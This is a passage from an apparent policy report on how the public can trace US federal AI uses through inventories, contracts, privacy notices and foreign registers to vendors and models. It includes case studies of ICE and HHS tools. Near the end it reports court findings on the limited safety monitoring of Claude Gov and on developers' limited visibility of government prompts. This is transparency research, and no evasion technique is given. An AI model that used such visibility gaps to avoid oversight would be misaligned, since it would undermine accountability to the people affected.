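The estimate is still 120, but the true total is 200. A tool with its own contract is easier for the inventory office to notice, and a contract search can find only tools of that kind. The inventory includes half of the uses on the researchers' list but only 30% of all uses. The estimate equals the true total multiplied by the inventory's coverage of all uses and divided by its coverage of the researchers' list, which here is 200 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 120. When the same uses are easy to find for both lists, the estimate is too low.

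The estimate can also be too high. Suppose an agency has 100 uses, with 60 in the inventory and 40 in the contract search. If the lists were independent, about 24 uses would be on both. But if managers believed that contractors' AI doesn't have to go in the inventory, as some IRS officials did, the overlap might be only 12. The estimate would then be 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, twice the true number.

Matching errors have a similar effect. If the researchers in the first example failed to recognise 5 of the 20 shared uses because the agency had given them different names, the overlap would fall to 15 and the estimate would rise to 160. This mistake is likely because many inventory entries have no ID and few name the product. Late entries also reduce the overlap if the two lists come from different dates.

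Splitting the uses into groups removes some of the bias. For the tools with their own contract, the formula gives the correct total, 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. For the chatbot casework it gives no estimate, because the contract search found none of those uses and the overlap is therefore zero. Researchers would need a different second list for that group, such as a survey of examiners or a sample of the prompts that the platform's administrators can read.

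## What vendor documents and other countries' registers disclose

Officials who write inventory entries for AI tools their agency has bought rely largely on what the vendors tell them. Vendors often say little about the models inside their products, sometimes because they know little and sometimes because nobody asks. Other governments have tried different disclosure rules. The UK's public register, unlike the US inventory, has a field for the model's name.

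### What vendors write in FactSheets

The best evidence on vendors comes from state and local government. In 2023 a group of American public bodies formed the GovAI Coalition, partly because the companies selling them AI knew far more about the products than the buyers did. The coalition now has more than 600 members. Its main tool is the FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and test results. Completing it is voluntary, except for vendors that want to join the coalition. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry.

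*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The team also spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten officials.

Vendors were clearest about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring it. Vendors that gave figures seldom described the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A benefits office couldn't tell from this whether the test included four-hundred-page files or counted leaving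 out a doctor's letter as an error.

A vendor can complete the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* without naming the underlying model, because the form requires only a "general description" of the model and gives "large language model" as an example. Tallowfield Systems, the invented vendor in the benefits example, could give a complete answer with those three words. Kuehnert and colleagues don't count how many vendors named the model. The question about updates is more useful for tracing, because the vendor has to explain how often the models change and whether a customer can stay on the current one. One vendor answered that updates happened "frequently".

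Some vendors told the researchers that they couldn't answer questions about training data because they built on another company's model and had no access to that information. This justifies a vague answer about training, but not leaving out the model's name, since a company that sends its customers' prompts to GPT knows it is using GPT. Several interviewees suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form because "everyone is using GPT", so they evidently didn't consider the name a secret. They were more protective of their prompts and fine-tuning methods, and one worried that a competitor could use a public records request to get anything a vendor wrote down.

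Officials wanted different things from the form. A city finance specialist cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. An AI programme manager always wanted to know about training data. The coalition's own review mostly checks that vendors have filled in the form, so each government has to judge the answers itself, and many lack the expertise. Officials often rely on security certificates instead, which wouldn't reveal that a tool leaves things out of its summaries. The form seems to work best as the start of a conversation. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use it against them.

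Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments combine FactSheets with audits, pilots and tests of their own. Their sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since it includes only vendors that chose to take part. We can also learn little from it about companies like Palantir, because no vendor interviewed had more than 200 staff. A federal agency making a large purchase has more bargaining power than a small city and can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

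The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) requires bidders to declare whether they or their subcontractors will use generative AI, and to give details if so. If the IRS had asked a similar question about AI of any kind, it might have learned much earlier that ID.me was using AI to verify taxpayers.

### What federal agencies know about the tools they buy

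Federal agencies have lacked basic information even about tools they considered risky. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* counted 1,757 uses in the 2024 inventories, excluding those of the Justice, Education and Transportation departments, which had not yet published theirs. Agencies had marked 227 of these uses as likely to affect rights or safety, and commercial vendors had developed more than half of the 227 on their own.

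Agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 of the 227. They left that question blank for another 60, so they lacked access in about 63% of the cases where they answered. For at least 25, agencies reported that no documentation existed on the data used to train and evaluate the tool. These included algorithms that Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration use to scan travellers' bodies for threats. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring a tool to predict chronic disease from a company that had trained it on veterans' medical records, and reported that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data".

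Most of these tools probably don't contain a general-purpose model, and source code matters less for those that do. Reading a language model's code wouldn't show an official why the model left a letter out of a summary. The official would learn more by running the tool on a few hundred old files, and would need to know which model the tool used to repeat the test when the model changed.

Industry groups argued against broad disclosure while the Biden administration's rules were in force. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association wanted agencies to decide case by case how much transparency they needed. The US Chamber of Commerce told OMB that the government should not request specific training data. Palantir asked OMB to avoid "rigid documentation instruments" and let vendors describe the risks in context. Vendors generally preferred to supply scorecards, which summarise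 a model's data and techniques without revealing trade secrets. Cari Miller, a co-founder of the AI Procurement Lab, called scorecards "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point".

Industry has a reasonable case against disclosing training data. Few agencies could do much with a developer's full dataset, and the FactSheets suggest that a long form can produce many vague answers. But these arguments don't give vendors a strong reason to hide the model's name from the customer. A vendor that divides work among several models might consider the arrangement a trade secret, and could then tell the agency in confidence. The public still wouldn't know which models were used, but the agency could find out which of its tools were affected when a developer withdrew a model.

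### What registers usually contain

Public AI registers are still uncommon. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three of them had a compulsory list of uses, and ten had a voluntary one.

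Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers covering 72 countries, and sorted the registers' questions into 23 common fields. Every register gave the name of each system and the organisation responsible for it, and most also gave a description, a stage and a type of technology. None of the 23 fields records the underlying model. Some registers may still have a field for it, because they left out fields that were specific to a single source.

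By their count, only the US and Dutch registers had a field for risks, only the US and French registers had one for outside evaluation, and only the US register had one for appeals. The US form also had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but the lowest average completion rate, 54.9%. Argentina's register had five fields, all filled in. The US form would be among the best in the world if agencies filled it in, though even a complete entry could leave out the model.

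### The UK's standard

The UK's public register is the most likely to identify a model. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), central government departments must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that has a significant influence on a decision with public effect, or that interacts directly with the public. "Significant influence" is a lower threshold than OMB's "principal basis", and the benefits office's summaries would probably meet it.

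Each record has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists such as journalists and researchers. The longer part lists any outside suppliers the department uses. For example, in the Office for Students' *Teaching funding allocations*, which covers the formula the higher-education regulator uses to distribute money, the entry for "external supplier involvement" is "No".

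The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) describes a redesign that grouped the questions on models and datasets, in line with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. Departments give each model's name and version in this section. The Government Digital Service revised the form again in May 2025 to suit pre-trained models and off-the-shelf products. If the benefits office were British, a claimant's lawyer could find both Tallowfield and the model that wrote the summaries in the office's record, if Tallowfield had told the office which model it used. The form also has a heading for appeals and review, so Das and Guha's count of one register with an appeals field looks too low.

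The UK register's main weakness is its coverage. It held 59 records from all levels of government in May 2025, and Das and Guha found 133 in mid-2026, compared with 3,611 entries in the US inventory. Das and Guha also compared the 133 with 135 British uses in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European list, and could match only six. The formula for estimating a total from two overlapping lists gives 133 × 135 / 6, or about 3,000. That is surely too high, since the researchers will have missed some matches and many of the uses on the European list are pilots that British rules may not cover. But the small overlap suggests that the register is missing many uses. The standard is only a recommendation outside central government, though some local councils have published records.

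### Canada's register

Canada's federal register is less useful for tracing models. Das and colleagues summarise an earlier study, which found that the register emphasises technical capabilities and efficiency and contains little about staff judgement, training or how departments handle uncertainty. Das and Guha also don't list Canada among the countries whose registers have fields for risks, legal basis, outside evaluation or appeals.

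About 44% of the register's entries are still in development, so the public can learn of some tools before they affect anyone. A reader could find out that a department planned to summarise claimants' files, but probably not which model it would use or how someone could challenge the result.

### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to give information to the companies that build on their models. It also requires public bodies to register high-risk uses.

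The AI Act's duty on developers has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A developer must give any company that builds on its general-purpose model documents that describe the model's version, capabilities, limits and acceptable uses. Developers of open-weight models are mostly exempt. These documents would help the vendors who told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't get such information. But the Act doesn't require the developer to publish the documents or send them to the agency, so an agency would still have to ask its vendor.

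The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthens the position of an intermediary that sells a high-risk system. The intermediary and its model supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, and the amendment lets regulators fine companies that don't. This applies to open-weight general-purpose models too. There is a gap when a company turns someone else's general AI system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. The original company must normally help by handing over documents, but it does not have to help if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed in that way.

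The registration duty covers a list of high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The seller of a system registers it in an EU database, and a public body that uses the system adds its own entry, which summarizes its assessment of the system's effects on people's rights. Neither entry has a field for the underlying model.

The amendment postponed the rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits tool on sale in 2027 could therefore stay out of the database until August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside a product would count as a significant change. If it did, vendors that replaced a model would have to register sooner, which would give them a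 reason to keep an old model longer than they should.

The Act has a similar category to "presumed high-impact but not". Unless a system on the high-risk list profiles people, a company can decide that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Tallowfield might well argue that a summary is preparatory. The company still has to register the system and state which exception it relies on, but the 2026 amendment removed the summary of its reasons from the entry. Regulators can request the full assessment, but the public can't see it. OMB, by contrast, started requiring a written justification in the US inventory in 2025, although many agencies wrote poor ones.

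Police and migration authorities get a much larger exemption. They register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the database, with fewer details, and only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read it. The US inventory is more open about such agencies. For example, anyone can read that ICE uses language models to summarise tips and that Palantir supplies the tool.

### What each regime would reveal

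The table assumes that everyone fills in the forms properly, so it shows the most that a reader could expect to learn.

| Regime | Who can read it | Intermediary | Model | Purpose | Safeguards | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory, full entry | The public | Vendor's name, for pilots and deployed uses | Only if the agency volunteers it | Yes | Deployed high-impact uses only | Deployed high-impact uses only |
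| GovAI FactSheet | The public, for most sheets | Yes | Type only | Yes | The vendor's own account | No |
| UK standard | The public | Yes | Name and version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada's register | The public | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Very little | Probably not |
| EU documentation from developers | Companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Acceptable uses, but not the agency's own use | The model's limits | No |
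| EU registration, from December 2027 | The public, except for police and migration systems | Yes | No | Yes | Summary of the rights assessment | No |

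## Tracing a use from the agency back to the model

Nobody publishes a table that links inventory entries to models. To find out which model summarised a claimant's file, a reader has to combine records that different offices wrote for different reasons. Most of these records are public, but piecing them together takes time.

### The method

1. Find the entry. Search the agency's own inventory page as well as the government-wide file, which combines lists from 56 agencies by Government Executive's count. Search the descriptions and outputs too, because agencies often call a language model a "solution" or an "assistant". If there is no individual entry, check the commercial-product list, where OMB has agencies certify only that such uses exist. Save a dated copy, since the agency may later overwrite it.
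2. Read the vendor field together with the answers on how the agency got the system, which approved system it belongs to and what data it uses. For the benefits office's invented entry, these give a company (Tallowfield Systems), a system (Claims Management Platform) and the fact that somebody else trained the language models.
3. Find the contract. Search USAspending.gov, the public database of federal awards, for the vendor, and compare each award's description, dates and paying office with the entry. If the tool also appears in the 2024 inventory, look there for the contract identifier that OMB later dropped.
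4. Find the privacy notices. Agencies write a privacy impact assessment for technology that collects identifiable information from the public. They publish a system-of-records notice when they keep files that staff look up by a person's name or number. Search for the approved system's name, and note when the agency last revised each document.
5. Work out which models the supplier's platform offered when the agency made the decision. Archived product pages and release notes help, but check that they describe the government edition.
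6. Label the result confirmed, probable or unknown.

Each link in the chain is best labeled separately as confirmed, probable or unknown. A link is confirmed if the agency, the supplier or a court has named the company or model for this particular use. It is probable if the records leave only one realistic candidate, for instance because the supplier's product ran on a single developer's models at the time. Otherwise it is unknown. Every link for the VA's cybersecurity tool is confirmed, because the VA named "Claude Sonnet" in its entry. For the benefits office, the vendor and the presence of a language model are confirmed, but the developer is unknown.

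Separate labels also keep small doubts visible. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of having the right entry, 80% sure of the contract and 70% sure of the model that the product used under that contract. Each link is probable, but the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

The fifth step is usually the weakest. A list of the models on a platform can rule some out, since a model released in August can't have written a summary in May, but it can rarely show which of the remaining models an agency used. Atkinson and O'Bryan similarly consider inventories and procurement records better evidence of what an agency has licensed or acknowledged than of what its staff routinely use. They still rate such records as more reliable and detailed than their own method of detecting AI-written text.

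### How many entries name a vendor

Agencies leave the vendor field blank in most of the entries that matter most. AI Analytics counts 115 answers among the 445 high-impact entries, or 26%. Reading those answers one by one lowers the figure, because at least 17 of them don't name an outside supplier:

| Answer in the vendor field | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)" | 4 |
| "AI Service Provider" | 4 |
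| Open-source development | 3 |
| "Not available" | 2 |
| A government body | 2 |
| "Vendor proprietary" | 1 |
| "Python", a programming language | 1 |

That leaves at most 98 high-impact entries, or 22%, that name an outside company, institution or product.

The VA lowers this figure, as it does most figures about high-impact uses. It has 215 of the 445 entries but supplied at most two of the 115 answers. Among the other agencies, about half of the high-impact entries have something in the field. Deployed tools are a fairer test, because OMB doesn't require a vendor's name before the pilot stage. Percentages given by Das and colleagues imply about 227 deployed high-impact uses, and agencies filled in the field for 99 of them, or roughly 44%.

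Many of the names belong to companies that sell face matching, licence-plate readers or searches of people's records. Others supply medical, translation or financial-modelling software. A few answers name OpenAI. The Social Security Administration wrote "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two benefits-processing tools, the Policy Assistance Tool, which is a pilot, and the Vocational Assessment Assistant Tool, which is deployed. The vocational tool belongs to the office that runs the agency's disability information systems, so it is one of the closest real counterparts to the invented benefits office. Social Security named both the intermediary and the developer in the existing field, which suggests that OMB could get much of the missing information by asking for both names there.

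Other answers show that a search for a contract will fail. For the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, ICE explained that the Japanese company NEC is CBP's vendor and that ICE "does not contract directly with NEC". The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives has six entries for tools, including Palantir, that it reaches through state, local or regional partners. Someone who searched for the bureau's payments to Palantir might find none and wrongly conclude that its agents don't use the software.

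### Matching records that share no number

The inventories, spending data and privacy notices have no ID column in common, so a reader has to link them by comparing names and descriptions. Das and colleagues linked inventories across years, and their work is a useful example because they explain how they made each kind of match.

The first matches needed little judgement and came from four rules, applied in order. Two entries matched if they had the same ID, the same title, or the same title under a different bureau, or if one title began with the other. The last rule caught a National Archives search tool whose title gained "(aka ArchiAI)" in 2025. The four rules produced 1,162 of the 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025.

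For everything else they used their weighted similarity score, which depends mostly on the title. For example, two Homeland Security entries, the Climate Change Assessment Tool from 2024 and the DHS Asset Assessment Tool from 2025, scored 0.51 for title similarity and 0.18 for description similarity. If their bureaus were identical, the total is (0.72 × 0.51) + (0.20 × 0.18) + (0.08 × 1) = 0.48. The author who reviewed the pairs rejected this one, accepted others and marked some as uncertain.

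| Earlier title | Later title | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype) | Taxpayer 90 | 0.51 | Accepted |
| Climate Change Assessment Tool | DHS Asset Assessment Tool | 0.48 | Rejected |
| NIH Grants Virtual Assistant | NBS Virtual Assistant | 0.56 | Uncertain |

The pair the reviewer couldn't decide on had the highest score, and the accepted pair scored only 0.03 more than the rejected one. Agencies build titles from the same few words, such as "assistant", "assessment" and "tool", so unrelated products look alike. The two Taxpayer 90 descriptions scored zero for similarity, so the reviewer presumably relied on the unusual name. The later title also dropped "Palantir", so a search of the 2025 titles for the company would have missed that entry.

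The method also pairs each entry with at most one other, so when an agency merges two tools into one entry or splits one tool into two entries, at least one entry has no partner. Different entries can share a title. The Justice Department has two high-impact entries titled "Veritone", one for its Criminal Division and one for the whole department, and a reader can't tell from the titles whether the department bought the product once or twice.

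Even an ID can be misleading, because the AI Analytics site assigns its own keys, which look official. The site lists ICE's résumé-screening tool as DHS-0144, while the data that Das and colleagues used lists it as DHS-2556. The site also gives Social Security's Quick Disability Determinations Model the key SSA-2831, although the agency published no ID for it in 2024 or 2025. A reader who quotes one of the site's keys in a records request may confuse the office that receives it.

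Nobody has a verified set of correct inventory matches, so Das and colleagues couldn't measure their error rate. They plan to publish the linked data with the rule or score behind each match, which would let other people check the doubtful ones. Someone tracing a single tool can also make their work easier to check by recording which candidates they rejected and why.

### Joining the inventory to other kinds of record

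Lurie, Fauser and colleagues (2026) tried to link a wider set of records in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*. According to Das and colleagues, Lurie's team matched 2024 inventory entries to 2025 ones and compared the inventory with two other kinds of disclosure, system-of-records notices and information-collection requests. An agency files an information-collection request with OMB before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions, for example on a claim form. For the benefits office, the request would cover the claim form, the system-of-records notice would cover the file that holds the answers, and the inventory would cover the AI that reads the file.

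Together the three could show a claimant most of the route their information took. But Lurie and colleagues found systems hard to follow from one kind of record to another or from year to year, because the records have no lasting identifiers and divide things up at different scales, and the inventory changes only once a year.

Lasting identifiers would be the easiest of these to supply. Differences of scale are harder to fix. A system-of-records notice covers a body of records, such as all disability claims, which several computer systems may use, and one of those systems may contain five AI tools. The correct match is then one notice to five entries, which no similarity score can reduce to a one-to-one match. Timing also complicates matching, because an agency can revise its privacy paperwork in any month. A notice that doesn't mention AI may be older than the tool.

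Das and colleagues recommend giving inventory entries permanent public IDs, explicitly linking entries that agencies rename, merge or split, and logging changes to the inventory questions. These steps would largely remove the need to match one year's inventory to the next. Connecting an entry to its contract or privacy notice would also require agencies to put the same ID on those documents, and even then a reader could usually trace the use only as far as the vendor.

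### Four uses

The labels below come from applying the method to three uses at ICE and one at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The method did not trace any of the four back to a developer.

| Use | Official label | Supplier | Does it use a general-purpose model? | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE tip processing | Not high-impact | Palantir | Confirmed | Unknown |
| ICE's ELITE | Presumed high-impact but not | Palantir | Confirmed | Unknown |
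| HHS grant and job screening | Probably not high-impact | Palantir and Credal AI | Probable | Unknown |
| ICE live translation | High-impact | Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown |

### ICE tip processing

DHS's entry for ICE's tip tool, in use since 2 May 2025, confirms that Palantir supplies the tool and that it uses language models. DHS labelled the tool "not high-impact", a label it didn't have to justify.

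The contract is harder to identify. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Palantir has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system since 2014 and has a no-bid deal to keep developing it until at least April 2026. DHS lists the tip tool's approved system as Case Management & Analytics, which could be the same system under a new name, a successor or something separate. The ACLU also describes a newer Palantir project, ImmigrationOS, as an extension of the case-management system. A third contract, worth under $100,000, is with the agency that handles citizenship applications, and Palantir declined to tell Fortune (2026) what it was for. Anyone searching spending records for Palantir and Homeland Security has to choose among awards like these.

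FedScoop found that DHS's inventories did not mention Palantir until the one posted in January 2026, more than a decade after the company took over the case system. Part of the reason is probably that neither the 2023 nor the 2024 inventory form asked for a vendor's name.

DHS identifies the model only as "commercially available". Albergotti reported that Claude was on Palantir's platform for classified work, but that isn't evidence of which model ICE's tip line uses. Palantir knows which models it connected, so ICE could find out by asking.

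DHS describes human review only briefly. It says the summary gives analysts "a high-level understanding of a tip before they review its details", which implies that an analyst reads every tip. But DHS also expects the tool to help staff act faster on tips that the model recommends for urgent categories, so a tip that the model puts in a less urgent category may wait, even if an analyst eventually reads it carefully. For a tip in another language, the analyst sees an English summary and can press a button to translate the fuller text. An analyst who doesn't read that language would be checking a machine-generated summary against a machine translation, possibly produced by the same model, since DHS doesn't specify what does the translating.

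### ELITE

ICE's deportation officers have used ELITE since 7 June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants and put them into a standard format. Officers then decide which leads to act on and share them with other offices.

Palantir is again the confirmed supplier, but the approved system is "Palantir Federal Cloud Service", which sounds like the company's hosting service rather than one of ICE's own systems. Searching for privacy notices under that name could bring up other agencies' paperwork. A better search term is the Enforcement Integrated Database, which DHS names as a source the models read. The search for the developer ends with nearly the same stock sentence as for the tip tool.

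DHS describes human review in more detail here because it had to explain why a tool presumed to be high-impact wasn't. It wrote that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions", and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation in which people also check the source of the AI's output. DHS concluded that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for any decision, since the AI only extracts addresses.

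The news site 404 Media, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), describes the tool as an app that fills a map with people ICE might deport, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it could detain might be living. 404 Media based its reporting on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony from an ICE official.

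Both accounts could be accurate, because DHS was describing the AI component and 404 Media was describing the whole app. But the whole app matters to someone who opens the door to ICE officers. If a model misreads an apartment number in a ten-year-old warrant, the map could show the wrong home, and its residents may have no connection to the warrant. Officers would catch the mistake if they opened the original document before setting out. The case for the label depends on whether they do, but DHS published nothing on how often officers check the original or how often a check changes an address. It also left the confidence score out of its list of outputs, so readers can't tell whether a language model helps produce it.

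The data sources are also uncertain. DHS wrote that the models use ICE data "from multiple sources" but named only one. In January 2026, Fortune covered allegations that ICE uses a Palantir tool that draws on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If that tool is ELITE, the trace should include the privacy notices for Medicaid records, which someone reading only DHS's entry would have no reason to look for.

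### Grant and job screening at HHS

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the foster care and adoption systems and funds many outside organisations. The Story Exchange, summarising a report in Wired, writes that HHS has used Palantir's software since March 2025 to screen grant applications and job descriptions for compliance with President Trump's orders on gender and on diversity, equity and inclusion. ACF officials reportedly use AI tools to audit existing grants as well as new applications. Wired put Palantir's earnings from HHS at $35 million.

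The commercial contracts database HigherGov (2025) lists a $500,326 award on 16 September 2025 to Credal AI, the other supplier in this case, with the identifier 140D0425C0056. The first six characters of an identifier stand for the buying office, the next two for the fiscal year and the ninth for the type of purchase, in this case an ordinary contract. The buying office here is the Interior Business Center, a part of the Interior Department that buys on behalf of other agencies, so someone who searched only for contracts that HHS itself had signed could miss this one.

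The award is for an ACF "Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Platform", so it probably involves a general-purpose model, but the title doesn't mention screening grants. The award came six months after the screening began. Credal may have worked under an earlier purchase, or it may have joined later, after Palantir's software had done the early screening alone.

In its privacy impact assessment, HHS describes the Credal platform as software that lets ACF employees build their own AI-powered tools. The employee who built the screening tool could have picked any model on the platform, so a list of those models would show only which ones the tool might use. When HHS revised the assessment, it added résumés and biometrics to the personal data that staff may use on the platform, because the platform now connects to ACF's file storage. HHS also recorded that the platform now keeps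 its logs for less time. Deleting logs sooner protects the people whose files pass through the platform, but the logs are also likely to be the best evidence of which model read a particular application.

HHS probably didn't have to publish much about human review. The department labels hardly any of its AI high-impact, so the screening probably lacks the label, and the questions about staff training, fail-safes and appeals would not apply. Only the free-text descriptions could then explain what staff do with the AI's results. An applicant would want to know whether a person reads the applications the AI doesn't flag, and whether anyone records their own reason for the ones it flags.

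### Live translation at ICE

DHS's entry for the translation tool, in use since June 2025, comes closest to the disclosure OMB intended, though DHS was a year late in listing the tool as deployed. In FedScoop's report on the July 2026 update, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the entry "what a good disclosure looks like" because DHS had named the vendor, the risks and the steps it took to reduce them. Bowman added that ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not".

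The entry names the host, Microsoft Azure, but not the model. Agencies can use OpenAI's models on Azure, but Microsoft also sells a dedicated translation service there that runs on Microsoft's own models, so the translation tool may not contain a general-purpose model. Product pages from June 2025 would narrow the options for that month, but Microsoft or ICE could have changed the model at any time in the following year. Microsoft also supplies the State Department's Live Consular AI Language Augmentation, a high-impact tool. If the two agencies use the same service, one faulty update could affect both immigration and consular interviews, and the inventory has no field that would link the two tools.

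FedScoop doesn't report who, if anyone, checks the translations. Because the tool is high-impact and deployed, DHS has to answer questions about operator training, a fail-safe and appeals, and Bowman's praise suggests that it did so in some detail. But an officer's review is a weaker safeguard here than it would be for a written summary, because an officer who doesn't speak the language can't catch a mistranslation. An interpreter on call or a recording that someone could translate again would be better protection. Anyone ICE interviewed in August 2025 now at least has a public record that the agency was using the tool then, and a reason to ask for any recording.

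### When the public records run out

The next step for the two Palantir tools at ICE is a request under the Freedom of Information Act. A narrow request has the best chance of success. It should give the entry's title, agency, vendor and approved system, and ask which developers' models the tool used between two dates. The agency may withhold the answer as the vendor's confidential business information, or may not have it. Requests can also be slow. The ACLU notes that the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued under the same Act in 2017 over ICE's case-management system.

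A lawsuit over a decision can reveal more directly which AI tool was used. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a case about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship and cultural projects. DOGE staff first searched short project descriptions for words such as "equity", "tribal" and "immigrants". Later they used ChatGPT to classify the grants and draft reasons why each might be related to DEI. The court sharply criticised the process, and the government tried to blame ChatGPT for the discriminatory classifications.

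In that case the product and its developer are confirmed, though "ChatGPT" doesn't identify the version. The human review is also easier to judge than in any of the four traces, because the AI is known to have drafted the reasons as well as the classifications. If officials adopted those drafts unchanged, the use would fail Kupor's test for hiring, under which the AI's output is the basis for a decision if the recorded reason only restates the AI's. The grant holders learned this because they had lost money and could sue, but people whose names ICE's tools put on a map or in a queue may never find out that there was anything to challenge.

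## What model developers can see of government use

Tracing a use from the agency's side usually gets no further than the vendor. The developer may not be able to complete the trace either, because another company's computers often process the prompts. Even when the developer's own computers process them, the account may be in a software maker's name rather than the agency's.

### What reaches the developer by each route

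When an examiner clicks a button to summarise a file, the software sends the model the file and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the software maker. The request also identifies the account to bill, and the reply includes a token count.

In the benefits example, the developer would see Tallowfield Systems as the account holder, not the benefits office. The system prompt would probably reveal the use, because it would tell the model to summarise a disability claimant's evidence for an examiner. Token counts would reveal much less. A four-hundred-page file at 500 words a page is 200,000 words, or roughly 270,000 tokens, and a one-page summary is under 1,000. From those numbers alone, a developer could guess that someone was summarising long documents, but couldn't tell whether they were claimants' files or trade journals.

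The table gives the usual position for each route, though contracts vary.

| Route | Does the developer know the agency? | Do prompts and system prompts reach it? | Does it see usage volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription or government edition run by the developer | Usually, though a reseller can obscure it | Yes; the contract decides what it may keep or read | Yes |
| Cloud host | Not necessarily | Normally not | Probably totals, through the host's payments |
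| Integrator's platform, with the model on a cloud host | Only if the integrator tells it | Normally not | Totals at most |
| Integrator's platform, calling the developer's own API | Only if the integrator or the prompts reveal it | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only for the integrator as a whole |
| AI inside office software | It knows the software maker | Only if the developer runs the model | Totals for the software maker |
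| Agency platform such as USAi | It may know that the platform offers its model | No, according to GSA | Totals at most |
| Open-weight model on agency machines | No | No | No |

Developers see the most when they sell directly to the government. OpenAI's deal with GSA requires it to report data on use and savings, so it must be able to count what its government customers use. Developers see the least when they release open-weight models. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI points out that open release doesn't guarantee transparency about how others use a model.

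Google complicates the table because it is both a developer and a cloud host. If an agency uses Gemini through Google's own cloud, the company that trained the model also runs the servers. Keeping the agency's prompts from the people who build Gemini would then depend on Google's contract and internal rules rather than on a separation between two companies.

### Zero data retention and other people's logs

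Zero data retention is an agreement that the company running a model will not store prompts or answers after it has responded. The text still reaches the company's machines, where an automatic filter can check it and perhaps block it, but nobody at the company can look it up afterwards. If a developer heard in June that a benefits tool had been leaving doctors' letters out of its summaries since March, it would have no old summaries to examine. It would normally still have billing records showing the account, dates and token counts.

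A zero data retention agreement covers only the company that promises it. Tallowfield could have one with the developer and still keep every claimant's file on its own servers. The agency could also keep a copy, which would probably help a claimant who wants to appeal. It may be best for the claimant if the agency keeps a log for as long as an appeal is possible and the companies keep nothing.

When an agency uses a model through a cloud host, its contract is with the host, and any logs it turns on go into its own account. The host may also keep some text to check for misuse. The developer isn't a party to that contract and has no general right to read either set of records. The host has a business reason not to share them, since it may sell models that compete with the developer's.

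Data retention terms differ between products and between the commercial and government editions of the same product. Anyone who wants to know what a developer could see on a particular date therefore needs the terms that applied to that edition on that date.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail what Anthropic can see of the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, the version of Claude it built for national security customers. The lawsuit followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts risk scores but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't view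 the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before use, and Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests.

Most of this comes from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government had strong reason to challenge them and didn't. S&P Global reports that at an earlier hearing the government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way. Some civilian agencies may have a similar arrangement, because Anthropic agreed with GSA in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov across all three branches of government. The court's findings about prompts, however, were about the Pentagon.

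### What developers learn without reading prompts

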